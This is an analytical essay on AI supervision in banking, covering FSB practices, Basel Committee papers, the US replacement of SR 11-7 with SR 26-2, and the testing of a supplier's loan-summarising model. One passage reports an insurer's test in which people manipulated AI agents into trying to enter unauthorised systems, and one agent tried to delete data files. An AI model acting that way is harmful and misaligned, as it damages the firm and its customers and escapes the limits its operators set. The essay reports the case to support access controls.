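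The disagreement over cyber attacks is sharper. In July, GFMA warned against overemphasizing extreme scenarios at the expense of basics such as access controls and fixing known flaws. It said many proposed ways of recovering from an extreme attack were not yet ready for large banks. A few weeks later, Bailey asked firms to prepare for that kind of recovery. Both could be right, since the basics prevent more attacks and a recovery plan matters most when the basics fail. But a bank has a limited number of security engineers to do both kinds of work.

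### Objections that the draft leaves too much out

Better Markets called the draft's list of risks comprehensive "at the level of the individual institution". That qualification is important because, although the draft lists market correlation as a risk, none of its 12 practices would help a bank find out whether its competitors' models are about to make the same trade.

GFMA made a similar complaint about AI suppliers. It said that firms may have little bargaining power with them and few realistic substitutes, and that authorities should treat growing reliance on a few providers as a systemic risk instead of leaving each firm to manage it. GFMA's members would benefit from shifting some of this burden, but the argument is sound, because a bank that knows its own contracts with a supplier still can't see how many other banks would fail if that supplier did.

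The draft partly addresses this. It suggests joint exercises with AI suppliers and notes that authorities in some countries directly oversee suppliers they have designated as critical. Otherwise it calls for each firm to monitor its own exposure and plan an exit. That is useful, but if a major supplier failed, hundreds of firms might try to move to the same alternative at once.

The biggest weakness in the case for a lighter touch is that even a low-risk tool, such as a coding assistant, can add to banks' shared dependence on one supplier. Supervisors would need to collect a little information about suppliers from every bank and add it up, since inspecting each bank's assistant more closely wouldn't help much. Collecting this information is compatible with Bowman's approach as long as the totals include low-risk uses.

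Andrew Devin, who responded as an individual, accepted that the FSB had identified the main risks but asked whether the practices should also specify what evidence a firm needs to verify a decision made with AI. The draft suggests keeping many records, including logs of an agent's steps and earlier versions of prompts, but sets no standard for when they are sufficient. Such a standard would be valuable for loan decisions but wasteful for most summaries.

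The draft also had a limited purpose. Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* said it appeared amid concern about Mythos and cybersecurity. But Orrick (2026), another law firm, pointed out that the FSB had not developed the practices to address the risks of frontier models, although some of the practices would help.

### The final version and its place in US supervision

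The final version of 15 October kept the 12 practices and the emphasis on proportionality. According to DIGIT, it includes the case of a large life insurer that found in testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. This case, which was not in the draft, illustrates why an agent's access can matter more than the importance of its task. The final report also lists workforce deskilling as a risk, which was missing from the draft's discussion of risks.

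The FSB added material on suppliers' lack of transparency, as GFMA had asked. It also added material on documentation, where GFMA had wanted a lighter approach. That text could either create more work for firms or reassure them that their existing records are enough.

The practices could affect American banks through foreign supervisors as well as through the Fed. Bowman said in April that consistent expectations would be valuable to international banks, especially where foreign and domestic expectations conflict. The Fed's revision of its guidance on suppliers is an obvious way for ideas from practice 12 to enter American supervision. American banks evidently thought the text worth their attention, since respondents ranged from JPMorgan Chase to Friendship State Bank in Indiana.

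The evidence of American influence on the FSB is firmer. The draft takes its definition of "alternative data" in lending from a 2019 statement by US agencies, cites their 2023 guidance on suppliers, and refers firms to AI frameworks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also cites British, Canadian, Japanese and Singaporean authorities, so the American contribution was one of several.

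The draft lists the American agencies' April 2026 model-risk guidance among the documents that firms can build on when they assess AI. This citation fits awkwardly because the guidance does not apply to generative AI, such as a chatbot that an American bank might want to assess.

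## Whether existing model-risk rules can cover AI

Officials who worry about financial stability and officials who want lighter supervision both expect banks to manage many of AI's risks with existing controls. Regulators wrote many of those controls for statistical models, such as one that estimates a borrower's chance of default. A language model that writes a page about the borrower is much harder to check in the same way.

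### The Basel Committee's work on AI

The Basel Committee, whose texts have no legal force until countries adopt them, published a paper on financial technology in 2018. The paper set out five scenarios, according to the Committee's *Digitalisation of finance* (2024). In the mildest, existing banks modernise, and in the most extreme, customers deal directly with other providers and banks become irrelevant. The scenarios covered who would provide banking services and did not address whether anyone could check a model.

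In its *Newsletter on artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2022), the Basel Committee said it planned to keep discussing explainability, governance (including who is accountable for AI-driven decisions), and what wider use of AI might mean for the resilience of individual banks and for financial stability. It said that banks remain responsible for checking and overseeing models that others develop for them. The committee also said that the newsletter set no new guidance or expectations, so banks could learn which issues supervisors were considering but not what would satisfy them.

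Pablo Hernández de Cos, a former chair of the Basel Committee, said more firmly that banks must anticipate AI's risks as part of their day-to-day governance, according to ThePrint's *Banks told to anticipate risks from using AI, machine learning*.

By May 2024 the committee had found that most banks were using AI cautiously. In riskier applications, they often used AI to support a human decision or to check their main model.

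The committee gives an example of explainability from Italy, where some lenders use machine learning to help credit analysts, who make the final decision on each loan. The lenders are developing tools, including Shapley values, to identify the variables behind a rejection. A Shapley value measures how much an input, such as income or missed payments, moved an applicant's score. It is calculated by averaging the effect of adding that input to different combinations of the others. The lenders share the results with managers but not with customers.

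Only half of these lenders had fairness standards, and those relied on removing sensitive variables such as age and gender from the data. This is a weak safeguard because it leaves in features correlated with those variables, like the ones the lender in the FSB's draft removed. Some lenders also planned to stop having a person decide on fast loans after a test period.

Generative AI is harder to explain. The committee noted that these models may have hundreds of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and may answer similar questions differently over time. It added that the techniques used to explain older AI may not suit them. Some banks therefore restrict a model to a library of vetted documents, check that the sources it cites exist, or block public chatbots. The committee cautioned that many of banks' controls for new technology had not yet been through a full business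 cycle or a period of stress.

The 2024 report ends with eight implications for banks and supervisors, which are not formal standards either. Four apply most directly to AI models:

- Data need safeguards that match their importance.
- Banks should manage the risks of using service providers, and supervisors should look for providers that many banks share.
- Automation doesn't relieve a bank's board and senior managers of responsibility.
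- Banks and supervisors both need people who understand the technology.

The others cover changing risks, responsible innovation, competition from non-banks and cooperation between authorities.

Since then the committee has mostly monitored AI. In November 2025 it discussed banks' recent uses of AI and approved final principles for managing third-party risk (Basel Committee, 2025). In May 2026 it discussed what the most capable AI models mean for banks' cyber security (Basel Committee, 2026).

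In June, the Basel Committee followed with a report on technology failures other than attacks, and offered the practices in it as reference points for banks and supervisors. Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee report on ICT risk management range of practices* (2026) noted that industry panellists had recommended automation, including AI, with an appropriate level of human oversight. At its meeting on 18 November, the committee discussed AI-related exposures and data-centre financing, according to AiSeek's *バーゼル委、流動性原則の的を絞った改定へ市中協議に合意* (2026). Those topics seem closer to Barr's worry about AI as an investment than to the question of how to check a model.

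### SR 11-7 and its replacement

American banks had a much more detailed text in SR 11-7, a letter on model risk that the Fed and the OCC issued in April 2011 and the FDIC adopted in 2017. It defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A formula that turns an applicant's income and debts into a probability of default is a clear example.

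Under SR 11-7, developers were to state a model's purpose, justify its design and data, and test it. People independent of the developers had to validate it by examining the reasoning behind it and comparing its estimates with what happened. The bank was to monitor the model as customers and markets changed. Its board and senior managers were to set policies, assign responsibilities and keep an inventory of models. The letter called for "effective challenge" throughout, meaning criticism from people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed.

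Lael Brainard, then a Fed governor, applied SR 11-7 to AI in a November 2018 speech, *What Are We Learning about Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services?* She listed four areas where AI could affect banking, taken from the FSB's 2017 report: dealing with customers, back-office work, trading and investment, and compliance. Her discussion of controls drew mainly on the Fed's own guidance on models and suppliers. She pointed out that SR 11-7 already allowed for models a bank can't fully inspect, such as a supplier's proprietary software, as long as the bank limits the risk in other ways. She also said that scrutiny should match the risk of the use, which Bowman also stressed eight years later.

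On 17 April 2026, the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, also called SR 26-2. The law firm Davis Polk described it as more principles-based. The guidance keeps effective challenge, validation, monitoring and inventories, but it narrows the definition of a model to "complex" quantitative methods, leaving out simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that just follows rules. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

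The agencies also said that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with the guidance. But the agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or behave in an unsafe or unsound way.

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves the controls to each bank's own risk management and governance. The guidance still covers other AI, such as machine-learning credit models. Bowman explained that supervisors had gradually applied the old guidance beyond its original purpose. She had a point. A written summary is not a quantitative estimate, so a strict reader of SR 11-7 might have excluded language models from the start.

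The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin accompanying the new guidance, said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk generally and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. The Fed and four other agencies had asked about AI once before, in March 2021, as regreport.info's *Agencies’ RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention* (2021) reported.

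The OCC has since given its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of "super intelligence", which it announced in a bulletin of 4 November, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The term is the OCC's new name for AI, taken from an executive order, and it covers ordinary chatbots too. The framework (OCC, 2026) has 16 components, from data governance to internal audit, which apply mainly to generative and agentic systems. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however simple the technology. A basic agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps to draft internal documents.

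Morrison Foerster told clients in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the OCC's framework creates no enforceable standards. The framework also guides only OCC examiners, so it doesn't cover what the Fed's examiners should ask at the state banks they supervise.

### A supplier's model that summarises loan files

Suppose a bank uses a supplier's language model to summarise loan files. The model might reduce 200 pages of tax returns, bank statements and property valuations to one page for the loan officer. The bank can't see the model's training data, and the supplier updates the model without notice.

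This model is generative, so SR 26-2 doesn't apply to it. But the bank still has to choose some controls, and the traditional model-risk requirements are an obvious place to start.

| Demand | What still works | What fails | What can partly replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound development | Stating what the summaries are for and limiting other uses | Reviewing the training data and design | The supplier's description of its data |
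| Independent validation | Comparing summaries with the original files | Judging whether the model's design is sound | Comparison with staff-written summaries or another model |
| Continuing monitoring | Recording errors and repeating tests | Knowing when the model has changed | Notice of updates, fixed versions and frequent tests |
| Governance | Naming an owner, keeping an inventory, being able to switch the tool off | Approving every change before it takes effect | Contract terms and a way to work without the model |

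A bank can state a language model's purpose more easily than it can enforce it. A model that predicts loan defaults does only that, but a language model meant to summarize loan applications will also answer an officer who asks whether to approve one. *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026) described banks racing to understand the risks of such multi-purpose tools. The bank could let officers request only a standard summary, without a box for their own questions.

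The missing training data is a harder problem. Crosman (2026), in *Do banks need a nutrition label for their AI model data?*, reported growing interest in an industry council's idea for a label describing data and its sources. Such a label might show that the training data contained few small-business accounts, but the bank would have to trust the supplier's description. The bank can test for bias more directly by changing only the applicant's name or address in a set of files and checking whether the summaries become less favourable.

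Outcome testing is the best substitute for seeing inside the model. The bank's staff could take 300 old files, list the facts that matter in each, such as income, debts, missed payments and the value of the property, and check the model's summary of each file against the list. If they find no serious errors, the bank can be about 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below 1%, provided that future files resemble the old ones. This is useful evidence, but if the bank handles 10,000 files a year, an error rate just under 1% would still mean almost 100 seriously wrong summaries.

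The unannounced updates weaken this evidence because the model the bank tested in March may not be the one it is using in April. In its framework, the OCC suggests reassessing a tool after a material change, but the bank can't do that if it doesn't know the model has changed. It could instead rerun the 300 files every week.

If an update raises the error rate from 1% to 3%, the bank would expect about nine errors in 300 files instead of three. If it suspends the tool whenever it finds seven or more, it has about an 80% chance of catching an update this bad on the first test, and about a 3% chance of suspending a model that hasn't got worse. It would probably miss an update that made the tool less accurate only on a rare type of file, such as those of borrowers with income from abroad, so the test set should include plenty of unusual cases.

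Human review catches facts the model invents much more easily than facts it leaves out. If the model invents a missed payment, the loan officer can look for it in the file and find that it isn't there, which is quick if the summary gives a page number for each fact. The page numbers wouldn't explain how the model works, but they would let the officer check what it wrote. If the model leaves out a real missed payment, the officer would notice only by reading the whole file, and then the summary has saved no time. A sensible compromise is for officers to check every fact that counts against the borrower, and for other staff to read a random sample of files in full.

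A fact the model leaves out is therefore mostly a risk to the bank, but the borrower is usually the one hurt when the model makes something up. If it treated a repaid debt as outstanding, for example, the bank could reject a good borrower. American lenders generally have to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, so the bank could then also give a false reason.

A contract can fix the update problem if the supplier agrees. The bank should ask for notice of changes, time to test the new version first, and the right to keep the old one for a few months. It should not keep the old version indefinitely, since it may have known security flaws. A small bank might not get any of these terms from a large supplier. It could instead run a model on its own computers. The Basel Committee listed this among the ways banks keep data from outsiders. Such a model changes only when the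 bank changes it, though the bank still might not know what was in the training data.

### Whether flexible principles are enough

The loan-file example gives some support to the view that flexible principles are enough. None of the demands became pointless, and the bank could partly replace each check that failed. A detailed 2023 rule on testing chatbots would probably be outdated by now. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argued that the agencies left generative AI out because it changes too fast for a fixed framework, not necessarily because banks can leave it ungoverned. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) also thought that examiners already had some of the tools they need.

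The Basel Committee reported in 2024 that most supervisors it surveyed considered their existing risk-based approaches appropriate for generative AI, and that banks were generally basing their controls for it on their model-risk frameworks. But the supervisors were judging their own approaches, and at the time banks used generative AI little and almost never for high-risk work. Their views may therefore not apply to AI agents that can move money.

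The opposing argument is that the agencies took generative AI out of the old framework without putting anything in its place. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to resolve many concerns about AI themselves. It cites a finding that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That figure is weak evidence about bank supervision, because there was very little generative AI to sue over in 2021 and the lawsuits aren't limited to banks.

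Regulators' later actions are better evidence of a gap. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that they had begun asking about AI in routine examinations. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that by October the Fed and two other US regulators were questioning banks about advanced models, including whether banks use Chinese technology and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. If examiners are already asking these questions, banks would benefit from knowing what examiners consider a good answer.

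*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state bank supervisors, which oversee about 79% of US banks, has also published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. Together with the OCC's framework, this material fills part of the gap, but a bank with both state and federal supervisors could face two different sets of questions.

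Some politicians want to go further. Pape's (2026) *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* reports that state attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which excluded agentic AI. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks. That complaint has little to do with how a model is defined, but it matters because even excellent principles won't achieve much if examiners can't press a bank that ignores them.

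On balance, the principles of model-risk management suit AI better than the arrangements for applying them. The bank with the loan files could work out most of the right tests from SR 26-2, even though the guidance excludes its model. But it could not learn from the guidance how much testing is enough, or whether it may keep using a model whose supplier refuses to give notice of updates.

### Where the Basel and American texts agree

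The Basel and American texts both call for controls in proportion to risk, and both leave a bank responsible for models it buys. Under both, a bank that can't fully explain a model may need other evidence. SR 26-2 mentions measures of interpretability and comparison with other models, while the Basel Committee described tools that explain a model's output after the fact and warned banks to understand the tools' limitations.

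These similarities don't show who influenced whom. SR 11-7 is 11 years older than the Basel newsletter, but American agencies sit on the committee alongside many others, and supervisors everywhere had long worried about bad models and careless outsourcing.

The Basel Committee described banks extending their model-risk frameworks to generative AI, whereas the American agencies excluded it from their own. The OCC's framework narrows this difference somewhat, because it treats some model-risk principles as useful for generative AI if banks adapt them to systems that change often and don't always give the same answer.

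SR 26-2 asks a bank to consider its own models together, in case several rely on the same data or assumptions. The Basel Committee wants supervisors to look across banks and assess the risks of many banks depending on the same provider.
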